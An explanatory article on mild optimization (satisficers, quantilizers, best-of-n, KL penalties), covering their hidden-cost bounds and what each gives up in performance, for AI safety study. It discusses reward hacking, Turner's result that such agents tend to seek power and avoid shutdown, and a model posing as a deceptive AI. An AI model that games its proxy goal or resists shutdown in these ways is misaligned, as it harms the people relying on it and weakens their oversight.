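# The performance cost of mild optimization and the pressure to loosen its limits

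## What a limit on optimization is and how its strength is set

Mild optimization, also called soft optimization or limited optimization, is an approach to AI safety in which designers limit how hard a system pursues its goal. The idea comes from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. People seldom manage to write a goal down in full, and a system that searches hard enough for a high score tends to exploit whatever they left out. Each version of the approach has a setting, usually a single number, that determines how strict the limit is. A stricter setting may reduce useful performance, by a little in some tasks and a lot in others. A limit that makes a system safer but weaker may not stay in place, because a developer with a rival or a user with a deadline may have good reason to loosen it.

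The field's stock example is an AI system whose task is to paint one car pink. Its designers give it a score of 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. This score is the proxy goal, which the system works towards. The true goal is what the designers want, including what they failed to write down. Here they want one pink car and the rest of the world left more or less as it was. The system can never be quite certain that it has succeeded, because the paint might peel or the camera might be faulty, so it ranks plans by their probability of success. A plan with a 0.9999 chance ranks above one with a 0.999 chance. A system that always takes the top-ranked plan therefore has a reason to paint spare cars, guard them, and gather paint and energy for repairs. A second pink car adds nothing to the score, but each of these steps slightly raises the probability that at least one car is pink.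 Scoring well on the proxy goal in a way that fails the true goal is loophole-seeking, which the literature also calls specification gaming or reward hacking.

The goal in this example already has a maximum of 1, but that did not help because the problem comes from the search. An optimization limit, or cap, is any rule that acts on the search by restricting how hard a system selects for its proxy goal. Asking for low impact is different, because a system that minimizes its side effects with full force may take strange measures to reduce them by a tiny amount.

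### Four limits and their settings

The oldest of these limits is satisficing, in which an agent (a satisficer) accepts any option that scores above a fixed threshold t. The idea goes back to Herbert Simon's work on human choice in the 1950s. For the car, t might be a 0.95 chance of success. A higher threshold means a weaker limit. Whoever specifies the task sets t, which is normally the developer, though a user who tells a system how good the result must be does something similar.

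Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer in a paper for a 2016 workshop, which MIRI's *New paper* summarizes. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, a trusted spread of actions, such as those a person could take, each weighted by the chance that a person would take it. The agent ranks the actions by the proxy goal, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random, in proportion to the base probabilities. Lowering q loosens the limit. At q = 1 the agent copies the base distribution, at q = 0.5 it picks from the better half, and as q falls towards zero it turns into a maximizer, an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action.

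LessWrong's entry *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design. A quantilizer with a moderate value of q is easy to approximate, though. A program can draw a thousand actions from the base distribution, score them, and choose at random among the best ten, which gives a q of about 0.01. Anyone who can edit the program can loosen this limit by changing the ten to a one.

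Best-of-n is the limit that people use every day, often without thinking of it as one. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) defines it as drawing n independent outputs from a reference model and keeping the one with the highest reward. With n = 1, the method is the same as using the reference model alone. A larger n raises the score and moves the outputs further from what the model would ordinarily produce. Developers, companies that deploy the model and users can all choose n, because the method needs only repeated calls to the model and some way to rank the results. OpenAI gave this control to paying users of Codex, its coding agent, according to an announcement quoted in the forum thread *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously*. *PatchFusion and the Pass@k-to-Pass@1 Problem* (Vaughan, 2026) puts the range at one to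 four attempts per task. Codex users read the attempts and pick one themselves, so their judgement replaces an automatic score.

The last of the four works during training. A KL penalty charges a model for drifting away from a reference model, usually the version that existed before this stage of training. The charge depends on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the new model's outputs, of the logarithm of how much likelier each output has become. In the form that Beirami and colleagues give, training looks for the model π that maximizes

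$$E_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where r is the reward (the proxy goal) and β is the price of drift. The exact solution multiplies the reference model's probability for each output by e^(r/β) and rescales so that the total is one. A high β keeps the model close to the reference, and as β approaches zero the restraint disappears.

Whoever trains the model sets β. In TRL, a software library for training language models, β is one line in a configuration. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* gives a default of 0.0 for GRPO, a common training method, so the penalty is off unless someone turns it on. A company or user who receives the finished model cannot change the β it was trained with, but can still run best-of-n with it.

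### Thresholds and quantiles

For one natural kind of satisficer, a threshold and a quantile are the same control expressed in different units. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) defines a satisficer that chooses at random among all the options scoring at least t. In one example, based on the video game Pac-Man, three possible outcomes score 10, 5 and 0. With t = 3, the outcomes scoring 10 and 5 pass, and the agent takes each of them half the time.

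Let q be the share of the base distribution that scores at least t. In the example, the three outcomes are equally likely in the base, and q is 2/3. A satisficer that draws from the passing options in proportion to their base probabilities picks each one with probability equal to its base probability divided by q. A quantilizer with the same q keeps the top share q of the base, which is the set of passing options, and draws from it in the same way. The two agents therefore behave identically, and raising t has the same effect as lowering q. In the example, raising the threshold from 3 to 6 means that only the best outcome passes and q drops to 1/3, which with three options is full maximization.

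The conversion between a threshold and q depends on the task, so keeping the threshold fixed does not keep the limit equally strong. Suppose one in ten of the ordinary ways to paint a car reaches a 0.95 chance of success. A threshold of 0.95 then corresponds to q = 0.1. On a harder job, perhaps only one ordinary plan in ten thousand reaches 0.95, and the same threshold corresponds to q = 0.0001, a far weaker limit. If no ordinary plan reaches the threshold, there is nothing to draw from, and Turner and Tadepalli's formula assigns every option a probability of zero. Someone would then have to lower the threshold or look for plans outside the base.

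An ordinary satisficer need not choose its plan at random. If its threshold is a 0.95 chance of success, a plan with a 0.99999999 chance is also acceptable. An agent could therefore satisfy the rule every time by taking the highest-ranked plan, searching as hard as any maximizer, or by building a separate maximizer to do the job. MIRI describes quantilizing as a formalization of satisficing. The formal version adds a random draw from a trusted base, and the safety guarantee depends entirely on that draw.

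### The bound on hidden cost

The guarantee concerns hidden cost, meaning harm that an action does but the proxy goal does not count. Here γ(a) is the probability of action a under the base distribution, P(a) is its probability under the quantilizer, and c(a) is its hidden cost, which is zero or more.

Actions outside the top fraction q have P(a) = 0. The actions inside it have a total base probability of q, so the quantilizer must scale each of them up by 1/q for the total to come to one, which gives P(a) = γ(a)/q. (An action that straddles the cut-off gets a little less.) So for every action, P(a) ≤ γ(a)/q: the quantilizer takes no action more than 1/q times as often as the base does. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

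$$\sum_a P(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q} \sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a).$$

The expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times the base's. The proof does not depend on which actions are harmful, so the designers do not have to know where their proxy goal goes wrong. MIRI reports the values from Taylor's paper as at most 10 times the base's cost at q = 0.1 and at most 100 times at q = 0.01.

Suppose a human painter would adopt a certain plan, such as seizing a paint factory, once in a million jobs. At q = 0.1, the quantilizer adopts it at most once in 100,000 jobs, and at q = 0.01, at most once in 10,000. A maximizer adopts it on every job if that plan ranks highest.

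These factors are upper bounds, which the increase in expected harm reaches only when all the harmful plans are in the top-scoring fraction. If harm is unrelated to score, the quantilizer's expected harm is the same as the base distribution's.

No other strategy can get a higher proxy score under the same guarantee. A strategy that took some action more than 1/q times as often as the base would break the bound if all the hidden cost were on that action. Any strategy that meets the bound for every possible pattern of costs must therefore take each action at most 1/q times as often as the base does. A quantilizer gets the highest proxy score possible under that cap by filling the top-ranked actions up to their limit. Getting more performance from the same base and proxy therefore requires lowering q or using knowledge of where the costs lie.

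This kind of selection can also be measured in bits. *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) proposed taking the fraction of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved, then the base-2 logarithm of one over that fraction. For a quantilizer, this is log2(1/q) bits. Each halving of q adds one bit and doubles the upper bound on hidden cost.

| Quantile setting q | Ceiling on expected hidden cost, as a multiple of the base's | Bits of selection |
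|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 6.6 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 10.0 |

Best-of-n has the same kind of ceiling, with n in place of 1/q. An output can be selected only if it appears among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n times its base probability. The bounds in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) imply the same factor in the limit. Keeping the best of ten outputs therefore has the same tenfold ceiling as q = 0.1, and choosing among the four attempts that Codex offers has a fourfold ceiling.

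The two methods still differ. The best of ten draws falls outside the top tenth of the base about 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power), whereas a quantilizer at q = 0.1 never does. Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL divergence of best-of-n from the reference model is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, with natural logarithms. For n = 10 this bound is about 2.0 bits, compared with 3.3 bits for the quantilizer. They also show that the true divergence can be much smaller. If a model has only two possible outputs, each equally likely, best-of-n can diverge from it by at most one bit, however large n is.

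A KL penalty gives weaker protection because it penalizes the average shift in behavior without capping how much more likely any single action can become. Suppose training raises the frequency of a one-in-a-million action to one in a hundred and leaves everything else in proportion. If that action is the harmful one, the expected hidden cost grows by a factor of ten thousand. Yet the KL divergence is about 0.08 in natural-log units, less than half of the 0.19 that the formula above gives for keeping the better of two samples. Bounded rewards do create a cap. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the exact solution makes no output more than e^(1/β) times as likely as before, which is a factor of about 10 at β = 0.43 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

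### What the bound requires

A limit of ten times the base distribution's expected hidden cost is useful only if that cost is low. If one action in a thousand in the base is a disaster, a quantilizer at q = 0.01 may cause a disaster as often as one time in ten. Choosing at random does not itself provide protection. Turner and Tadepalli consider a quantilizer whose base is uniform over outcomes, with no human habits in it, and prove that, like a maximizer, it favours the larger set of outcomes under most ways of assigning scores to outcomes. They interpret this as a tendency to seek power because staying switched on usually leaves more outcomes within reach than shutting down does.

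A base distribution can also be too narrow. A very accurate model of human behaviour may predict with near certainty what a person would do in a given situation. A quantilizer using that model as its base has almost no alternatives to choose from, so it performs about as well as plain imitation.

The other requirement is that hidden costs are never negative, meaning that no action in the base does good that the proxy goal leaves out. The pink-car example breaks this requirement, because human painters check that they have the right car before they start and the score gives no credit for the check. Suppose that half the plans in the base are careful, with a hidden benefit of 10, and half are careless, with a hidden cost of 10. The average hidden cost is zero, so the formula would put the ceiling at zero for any q. But if the careless plans score higher because they are quicker, a quantilizer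 at q = 0.5 picks only careless plans, and its expected hidden cost is 10. The designers could meet the requirement by measuring cost from the best case, so that careful plans cost 0 and careless ones 20. The base's expected cost is then 10 and the ceiling at q = 0.5 is 20, which is correct but no lower than the cost of a careless plan.

MIRI notes, citing Taylor's paper, that quantilizers also do badly where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Small human actions can have large good or bad effects far downstream. These effects may roughly cancel across the base distribution, but a quantilizer can keep most of the harm and lose the good that offset it. If the unseen effects have no limit in either direction, the only setting that keeps any guarantee is q = 1, which simply copies the base distribution.

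## How much performance a limit gives up

A limit lowers performance because the system passes over higher-scoring options. The size of the loss depends on how much better those options are than the rest, and so on how scores are distributed under the base distribution. If every ordinary way of painting a car turns out about equally well, even a strict limit gives up almost nothing. If one way in ten thousand is a hundred times better than all the others, a quantilizer at q = 0.01 does only about twice as well as the base distribution on average and misses nearly all of the possible gain.

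### Three spreads of results

The following cases are calculations on invented distributions, not measurements of any AI system. Each gives the average result of a quantilizer that draws from the top fraction q of its base. The calculations assume that a higher score on the proxy goal always means a better result.

If results follow a normal distribution, the average of the top fraction q lies φ(z)/q standard deviations above the overall average, where z is the cut-off that leaves a share q above it and φ(z) is the height of the curve at that point. This comes to 1.75 standard deviations at q = 0.1, 2.67 at q = 0.01 and 3.37 at q = 0.001. Starting from q = 1, successive tenfold loosenings of the limit therefore add 1.75, about 0.9 and about 0.7 standard deviations, while each multiplies the ceiling on expected hidden cost by ten. A near-maximizer that keeps only the best millionth of the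 base averages 4.95 standard deviations above the overall average, so a quantilizer at q = 0.01 gets more than half of that gain with a ceiling 10,000 times lower.

A standard deviation matters more in some jobs than in others. Suppose ordinary paint jobs earn an average of 60 quality marks with a standard deviation of 10. The quantilizer at q = 0.01 then averages about 87 marks and the near-maximizer about 110. If the standard deviation is only 1 mark, the two average about 63 and 65, and few customers would notice the difference.

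A power law has a much longer tail than a bell curve. With an exponent of 2, the share of base actions whose result exceeds x falls in proportion to 1/x², so results ten times as large are a hundred times as rare. The average of the top fraction q is 1/√q times the average of the whole base, so each tenfold loosening multiplies it by √10, or about 3.2. A quantilizer at q = 0.01 does ten times as well as its base, while the near-maximizer does a thousand times as well. The quantilizer therefore keeps about 1% of the near-maximizer's gain, compared with more than half under the bell curve. An investor choosing among start-ups may face a similar spread, since a few companies can return more than all the others together. The loss is smaller when the tail is thinner. With an exponent of 3, each tenfold loosening multiplies the average by about 2.2.

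Other tasks, such as proving a theorem, allow no partial success. Let p be the share of base actions that solve the task. If p is at least q, the whole top fraction consists of solutions, so the quantilizer always succeeds and the limit doesn't reduce performance. If p is below q, solutions fill only part of the top fraction and the chance of success is p/q. For example, if one in 10,000 base actions is a solution, the success rate at q = 0.01 is 1%. Loosening the limit by cutting q tenfold then makes success ten times as likely, until q reaches p and further loosening has no effect on performance.

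Best-of-n has almost the same chance of success on this task. With a hundred draws, the chance that at least one is a solution is 1 − 0.9999^100, also about 1%. A satisficer that accepts only a solution always succeeds if it can keep drawing until it finds one. But its threshold corresponds to q = p, so its expected hidden cost can be up to 10,000 times the base's.

| Quantile setting q | Bell curve: standard deviations above the base's average | Power law, exponent 2: multiple of the base's average | One-in-10,000 solution: chance of success |
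|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 3.2 | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 10 | 1% |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 32 | 10% |
| 0.0001 | 3.96 | 100 | 100% |
| 0.000001 | 4.95 | 1,000 | 100% |

The same system may encounter all of these spreads in one day, so no single figure describes how much performance it loses at q = 0.01. The figures also overstate the loss wherever the proxy goal is wrong, because some of the score the system gives up has no real value. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove for one such setting that limiting an agent's capability by the right amount averts catastrophe and still produces valuable outcomes.

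### What a KL penalty gives up

A KL penalty also only reweights what the base already contains, so the spread of results matters here too. If rewards in the base follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the exact solution of the penalized problem raises the average reward by

$$\sigma \sqrt{2\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}},$$

where the divergence is in natural-log units. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* contains a proof that no method can gain more than this for a given drift, as long as the tails of the base's rewards are no fatter than a bell curve's. A better training algorithm cannot raise that ceiling. Only a base with fatter tails can.

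For the same average drift, a KL penalty gives up less performance than a quantilizer. A quantilizer at q = 0.1 has a divergence of 2.3 and gains 1.75 standard deviations under the bell curve, while the formula allows 2.15. The gap is far larger for the one-in-10,000 solution. A quantilizer at q = 0.01 has a divergence of 4.6 and succeeds 1% of the time. With the same divergence, a model trained under a KL penalty could succeed about 57% of the time by making the solution alone some 5,700 times as likely as before. The quantilizer can make no action more than 100 times as likely, and this cap on individual actions accounts for nearly all of the lost success in this example.

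The square-root formula is exact for the bell curve and only an upper limit for many other spreads. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derive the exact gain for any spread of rewards. It equals β times the sum of the two KL divergences between the base and the trained model, one taken in each direction. That expression is hard to use before training, because it involves a model that does not exist yet, so they rewrite it as a covariance over the base's own outputs:

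$$E_{\pi}[r] - E_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left(r,\; \frac{e^{r/\beta}}{E_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[e^{r/\beta}]}\right).$$

A developer can therefore sample the base model, score the samples, and estimate how much performance would be lost at each value of β before training anything. The estimated reward is a weighted average of the rewards in the sample, so it can't exceed the highest of them. A thousand samples will usually not include a solution that the model produces once in 10,000 tries.

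Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared three methods with this limit on two tasks, answer safety and summarization. Best-of-n came close to the limit at every level of drift they tried. GRPO and PPO, an older training method of the same family, fell well short. So if training under a KL penalty gives disappointing results, some of the shortfall may come from the training method rather than the penalty. Best-of-n avoids that shortfall but needs n outputs for every answer.

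### The case that the loss is large

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) discuss satisficers and quantilizers, under the name of limited optimization, in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which describes Google DeepMind's approach to preventing severe harm from advanced AI. They accept the intuition behind these designs, that a system must search harder to find a loophole than to find the behaviour its designers wanted. But they expect "a significant performance cost" and do not expect them to be a cost-effective safety measure, because such a limit restricts an agent's planning and execution uniformly. It therefore weakens the agent on every task, including the many that have no loophole to find.

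Shah and colleagues' verdict is a judgement with no number attached. They note that researchers have not tested most of the methods in this part of their survey in frontier systems, and they ask for measurements of the trade-off in conditions close to real use. The all-or-nothing calculation suggests where the verdict is most likely to be right. A limit gives up no performance on tasks that ordinary actions in the base solve often enough, but it gives up a great deal on tasks that they almost never solve. People want highly capable AI largely for tasks of the second kind.

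In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Adam Jermyn tries to estimate the performance loss. He considers a quantilizer whose base is a generative model that has learned to produce humanlike text or actions. The operator prompts it with a description of a good person attempting the task, draws about 1/q outputs, and returns the best. With a single draw, the system acts like a random good person. It is very unlikely to take over the world and just as unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry, since both outcomes are rare in the base.

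Choosing from the top fraction q of outputs gives about log2(1/q) bits of selection and requires about 1/q samples. Each further bit doubles the number of samples, so ten bits take roughly a thousand and twenty bits roughly a million. Jermyn concludes that the method is probably not competitive with bigger models trained for longer.

The arithmetic is correct, but counting bits doesn't show how much they improve the results. Ten bits of selection raise the average result by about 3.4 standard deviations under the bell curve and multiply it by 32 under the power law. They also make a sufficiently rare solution about a thousand times as likely. Whether a bigger model would do more for the same money depends on how far the extra training shifts the base distribution, and Jermyn gives no figures for that. A developer can also train the bigger model and select among its outputs. A user who can't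 train a model may still find a hundred samples worth paying for.

Jermyn also objects on safety grounds. At a low q, the system returns outputs that the base seldom produces. It may write as a biologist more capable than any now living, or as a deceptive AI posing as one. He argues that a quantilizer is therefore more dangerous than its generative model to about the extent that it is more powerful. A commenter on his post accepts much of this but disputes the comparison, arguing that a quantilizer should be safer than systems that do not imitate people at all when the base really is safe and the task needs little filtering. This is a narrower use than Jermyn had in mind. A task needs little filtering only when p, the share of base actions that succeed, is not far below one.

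### A quantilizer as an optimizer with few bits of output

Another argument against quantilizers compares them with a perfect optimizer that can output only a short message. A quantilizer that keeps the top 2^(−n) of its base applies n bits of selection. According to the argument, it performs as well on any goal as an agent that always finds the best strategy it can write in n bits, give or take a fixed number of bits c that does not grow with n. At q = 0.001, the quantilizer would perform about as well as a perfect optimizer with ten bits of output, enough to choose one of 1,024 messages.

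One half of the argument shows that the quantilizer does at least as well as the optimizer. Suppose the base consists of strategies written as bit strings and gives short strings a good share of the total weight. There are fewer than 2^(n+1) strings of n bits or fewer, so the best of them should have a base probability of at least about 2^(−(n+c)). A quantilizer that keeps only the top 2^(−(n+c)) of the base never picks anything worse than that string, so its choice is at least as good as the optimizer's.

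The other half shows that the optimizer can match the quantilizer. A short program can use a pseudo-random number generator to list strategies that are a fair sample of the base. About one in every 2^n of them belongs to the top 2^(−n), so the first such strategy almost certainly appears within a small multiple of 2^n places. Writing its position takes about n bits, and the instruction to run the generator and carry out the strategy at that position adds a constant number of bits. An optimizer with n + c bits of output can therefore name a strategy from the quantilizer's top fraction, and it will output something else only if that is better.

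If the equivalence holds, quantilizing has the same drawbacks as restricting what an AI may output, an approach that safety researchers had already found unsatisfactory. An AI limited to a few bits of output can do little useful work, but those bits might still be enough to do harm if they identify a powerful program that something else then runs.

The equivalence is weaker than it looks at the settings people would use. A constant c of 20 bits, equivalent to a factor of about a million in q, would far exceed the 3.3 bits at q = 0.1. The first half of the argument also requires a base that favours short programs, which a base of human behaviour does not. A brilliant plan may fit in 15 bits of code even though car painters would adopt it less than once in a trillion jobs. With that base, the quantilizer can perform far worse than the bounded optimizer, and it is safer for the same reason.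 The comparison also covers only performance. If the best strategy is a loophole, the optimizer uses it every time, while the quantilizer's random draw makes it rarer.

### Ways to reduce the loss

Some of the inefficiency that Jermyn counts comes from a crude way of building quantilizers, in which a program samples repeatedly and discards most of the samples. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, showed that this is unnecessary in finite Markov decision processes, where an agent moves step by step among a finite set of states and its action at each step sets the odds of where it goes next.

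Kosoy treats the task as a game against an opponent. The agent picks a policy π, a rule for choosing actions. The opponent then attaches a hidden penalty to the states, as harmfully as possible, except that the average penalty under a trusted reference policy σ may not exceed 1. The agent's best policy under these rules, which Kosoy calls quantilal, is the one that maximizes

$$E_{Z_\pi}[R] - \eta \,\max_s \frac{Z_\pi(s)}{Z_\sigma(s)}.$$

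Here R is the reward in a state, and Z_π(s) is the share of time the agent spends in state s, with later steps counting for less. The ratio compares that share with the reference policy's share and plays the role of 1/q. A higher η makes the agent more cautious. When the weight on later steps shrinks by a constant factor at each step, at least one optimal policy depends only on the current state, and linear programming can find it in polynomial time. In this setting, quantilization is not fundamentally harder to compute than ordinary optimization.

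The result answers the objection about computing time only where someone can list the states and knows the odds of moving between them. Language models produce text in word fragments called tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible texts of a hundred tokens, so nobody can apply the method directly to a language model. The algorithm finds the best policy under the limit with less computation, but it doesn't reduce the other loss, because the limit still rules out the same high-scoring policies.

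For language models, the reply under Jermyn's post makes the more practical suggestion of training a student model on the filtered outputs. The developer does the bulk sampling from the base model once, keeps the top fraction q, and trains the student to imitate those outputs. At q = 0.01, one draw from the student then stands in for a hundred draws from the base model. Collecting 10,000 training examples takes about a million samples. Sampling afresh for every request would use as many after 10,000 requests, so a service with many users would soon save computation, not counting the computation used to train the student.

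Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, built quantilizers in much this way for three simple video games and simulations, training networks to copy only the highest-scoring human demonstrations. The quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation in one of the three. A strict filter leaves few demonstrations to learn from, about 38 if only the top 1% are kept in a task with 3,835. Carey also points out that the guarantee applies to the exact distribution over the top fraction, which a trained network only approximates. An error in the network could make some harmful action more common than the ceiling allows, and no one could tell from the value of q. In a 2026 comment thread on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, an advocate of risk-averse AI said that how to train a quantilizer was still an open problem.

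A better base model raises results without any change to q. Under the bell curve, improving the base model by one standard deviation raises results more than loosening q from 0.01 to 0.001. If a better base model raises the share of solutions from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, a quantilizer at q = 0.01 succeeds 10% of the time instead of 1%. Once the share reaches one in 100, the limit no longer reduces performance on that task. Better base models can therefore reduce how much performance a fixed limit gives up on today's tasks, although people with better models tend to move on to harder tasks.

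How the developer improves the base matters for safety, because the guarantee caps hidden cost at a multiple of the base's. Another reply to Jermyn proposes feeding a model's outputs back into its training, so that its typical output improves while the system keeps aiming at the same quantile. Suppose that each round keeps the top tenth by the same ranking. After three rounds the system draws from the top thousandth of the original base. The ceiling on its hidden cost has then loosened to 1,000 times the original base's, even though the developer has kept q at 0.1. Jermyn worries that a smooth path may lead from the behaviour of a median human to that of a very dangerous model.

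Prompting raises the same difficulty. Someone who wants better work from a language model can ask it to write as an extremely capable person, which improves the base without requiring more samples. Carey observes in a short forum comment that such a model is already quantilizing, with q equal to the chance that a human would have written the prompt. The 1/q bound applies for the same reason as before: conditioning on an event of probability q can make an output at most 1/q times as likely. For a prompt that a human would write once in a billion texts, the bound allows up to a billion times the hidden cost of ordinary human text, which is hardly a guarantee. A developer who relies on such a prompt for better results has to show separately that the prompted model is safe to use as a base.

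Carey argues in *When to use quantilization* that a quantilizer is worth using only if doing the job somewhat better than a human demonstrator is enough, and if the score rises steeply enough among fairly common actions to justify departing from imitation. The steepness required depends on k, the base's expected hidden cost, because a quantilizer can guarantee only its average score minus k/q. Under the bell curve, moving from plain imitation to q = 0.1 adds 1.75 standard deviations to the score and 9k to the worst-case hidden cost, so the guarantee improves only if k is below about a fifth of a standard deviation. Moving on to q = 0.01 adds another 0.9 standard deviations and 90k, so it improves the guarantee only if k is below about a hundredth of a standard deviation.

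## Why the loosest setting may not give the best results

The losses calculated so far assume that a higher proxy score means a better result. The main argument that modest limits reduce performance only a little is that this assumption eventually fails. As a system selects harder, its proxy score keeps rising, while the true result improves for a time and then gets worse. A limit set near the turning point would not worsen the true result, because the extra score it rules out would come from choices that nobody wants.

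The philosopher Sven Neth gives a small example in *Against Proxy Optimization*. Suppose people care equally about happiness, x, and beauty, y, so that the true value of a situation is x + y. Both draw on the same limited resources, so 2^x + 2^y may not exceed 20, and neither x nor y can go below zero. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy goal counts only x. At the start, x and y are both 3, and the true value is 6. Some resources are unused, so a system can raise x to about 3.6 without reducing y, which brings the true value to nearly 6.6. Any further increase in x reduces y. At x = 4, y has fallen to 2 and the true value is back to 6. The highest possible x is about 4.25, which leaves no beauty and a true value of also about 4.25.

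Neth takes the model from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who proved a general version of its outcome. If everything of value competes for the same limited resources, a system that fully maximizes the proxy pushes every feature the proxy leaves out to its lowest possible level. Whether this makes things worse overall depends on how much those features matter. Neth's condition for a worse result is that some omitted feature starts above its minimum, and every attainable situation with that feature at its minimum is worse than the start. A university department that counts publications probably meets this condition. It might gain by publishing more papers that are each slightly less significant, but it would be worse off if its papers had no significance, however many it published.

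The condition can fail, however. If x and y both start at 2, the same system again ends at 4.25, which is better than the initial 4. The theorem also describes only the end of the process and does not locate the turning point, which a developer would need to know to choose a limit.

### A guarantee with a peak

Carey sets up the problem so that a turning point can be calculated. In a robust reward problem, each action a has a known score U(a) and a hidden effect I(a), and its true performance is the sum of the two. The agent also has a set of demonstrations, which serve as its base distribution, and a guarantee that their average hidden effect is no worse than −k. The rationale for this guarantee is that a teacher may leave something out of the instructions but then has to show it by example. The agent must find the strategy that performs best when the hidden effects are as bad as the guarantee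 allows.

If hidden effects can only be harmful, k is an upper limit on the base's expected hidden cost, and the 1/q ceiling gives

$$E[\text{true performance}] \;\ge\; E_{Q_q}[U] - \frac{k}{q},$$

where the first term on the right is the quantilizer's average proxy score. Carey, extending Taylor's proofs, shows that no other kind of strategy has a better guarantee than a quantilizer with a well-chosen q. A strategy that gives any probability to an action outside the base has no guarantee at all, because all the harm might lie in that action. The same problem affects an agent that adds a bonus for resembling the demonstrations to its score and then always takes the single best action. When there is a continuous range of actions, any one of them has a base probability of zero.

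Lowering q raises both terms on the right. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and k is 0.01, with everything measured in standard deviations of the score.

| Quantile setting q | Average proxy score | Highest expected hidden cost, k/q | Guaranteed true performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.1 | 1.65 |
| 0.026 | 2.32 | 0.38 | 1.94 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 10 | −6.6 |

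The guarantee peaks near 1.94 at a q of about 0.026. Lowering q drops the lowest-scoring actions still in the selection. This raises the guarantee as long as those actions score below it, much as a class average rises when a below-average pupil leaves. At the best q, the cut-off score therefore equals the guarantee, about 1.94.

A cleaner base justifies more selection. When k falls from 0.1 to 0.001, the best q falls from about 0.18 to about 0.003 and the guarantee rises from 0.90 to 2.72.

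The spread of results matters at least as much. Under the power law with exponent 2, if k is 1% of the base's average result, the best q is 0.0004, which guarantees the system 25 times the base's average. At q = 0.01, which looks like a moderate limit, the guarantee is only 9 times that average, so most of the achievable result is lost even on worst-case assumptions.

In the all-or-nothing task, the guarantee does not peak at a moderate limit. Suppose one base action in 10,000 solves the problem and a solution is worth 1. If k is below 1/10,000, the guarantee keeps improving as q falls, until q reaches 1/10,000. If k is above 1/10,000, lowering q from 1 only makes the guarantee worse, so the strategy with the best guarantee is to imitate people who almost never solve the problem.

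### When the peak moves or disappears

The table shows guaranteed performance, which true performance matches only if the harmful actions are also the highest-scoring ones. Suppose all the hidden cost lies in the top thousandth of the base. A quantilizer at q = 0.001 then picks only harmful actions and performs at −6.6, and the stricter settings in the table also perform exactly at their guarantees. If harm is instead unrelated to the score, k and the guarantee are the same, but the expected hidden cost stays at 0.01 for every q. The quantilizer at q = 0.001 then performs at about 3.36, the best result in the table.

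The peak also depends on harm being able to grow very large. Suppose no action can do more than 3 standard deviations of hidden harm. A near-maximizer that keeps only the best millionth of the base averages 4.95, so it is guaranteed at least 4.95 − 3 = 1.95, which matches the peak. A moderate q has the best guarantee only when some actions could do more than 3 standard deviations of harm. Seizing a paint factory would do that much harm, but a loophole that wastes some paint might not.

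Small hidden benefits greatly weaken the guarantee. Under Carey's theorem, if an action's hidden effect can be good by up to c, the guarantee falls by a further (1 − q)c/q. In the bell-curve example, allowing for hidden benefits of up to 0.1 raises the best q from 0.026 to about 0.2 and cuts the guarantee from 1.94 to 0.95. The extra loss arises for the same reason as with the careful and careless car painters.

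If hidden effects can be good without limit but bad only up to a limit c, quantilizing loses all its advantage. Benefits among ordinary actions could then balance harm in every top-scoring action, so a small k doesn't limit the harm in the top fraction. With c = 3, the quantilizer at q = 0.01 is guaranteed only 2.67 − 3, or −0.33. An optimizer whose best action scores 4.95 is guaranteed 1.95, and an imitator is guaranteed −0.01. Carey proves that no strategy has a better guarantee than the better of optimizing and imitating. If c were 10, imitating would have the better guarantee.

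When hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only imitation has a guarantee, which is the base's average score minus k. Any other strategy takes at least one action more often than the base does and another less often. The first action could do enormous harm and the second enough good to balance it, so the demonstrations would look harmless on average while the strategy did arbitrarily badly. In *When to use quantilization*, Carey treats this as the right model for a fully general, autonomous task. The calculation with a peak therefore suits a contained job such as painting a car much better than open-ended work.

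### Setting the limit by the proxy's reliability

Choosing q this way requires knowing k, which careful inspection may not reveal. Suppose one base action in a million does 10,000 standard deviations of harm and the others do none. Then k is 0.01, the value in the table, but an inspector who examines a thousand actions has only about a 0.1% chance of seeing the harmful one.

Underestimating k lowers the guarantee more than overestimating it by the same factor. If k is really 0.01, a developer who believes it is 0.001 will choose a q of about 0.003, and the true guarantee will be roughly zero. A developer who believes k is 0.1 will choose a q of 0.18 and still be guaranteed about 1.39, which is 0.55 below the best possible guarantee.

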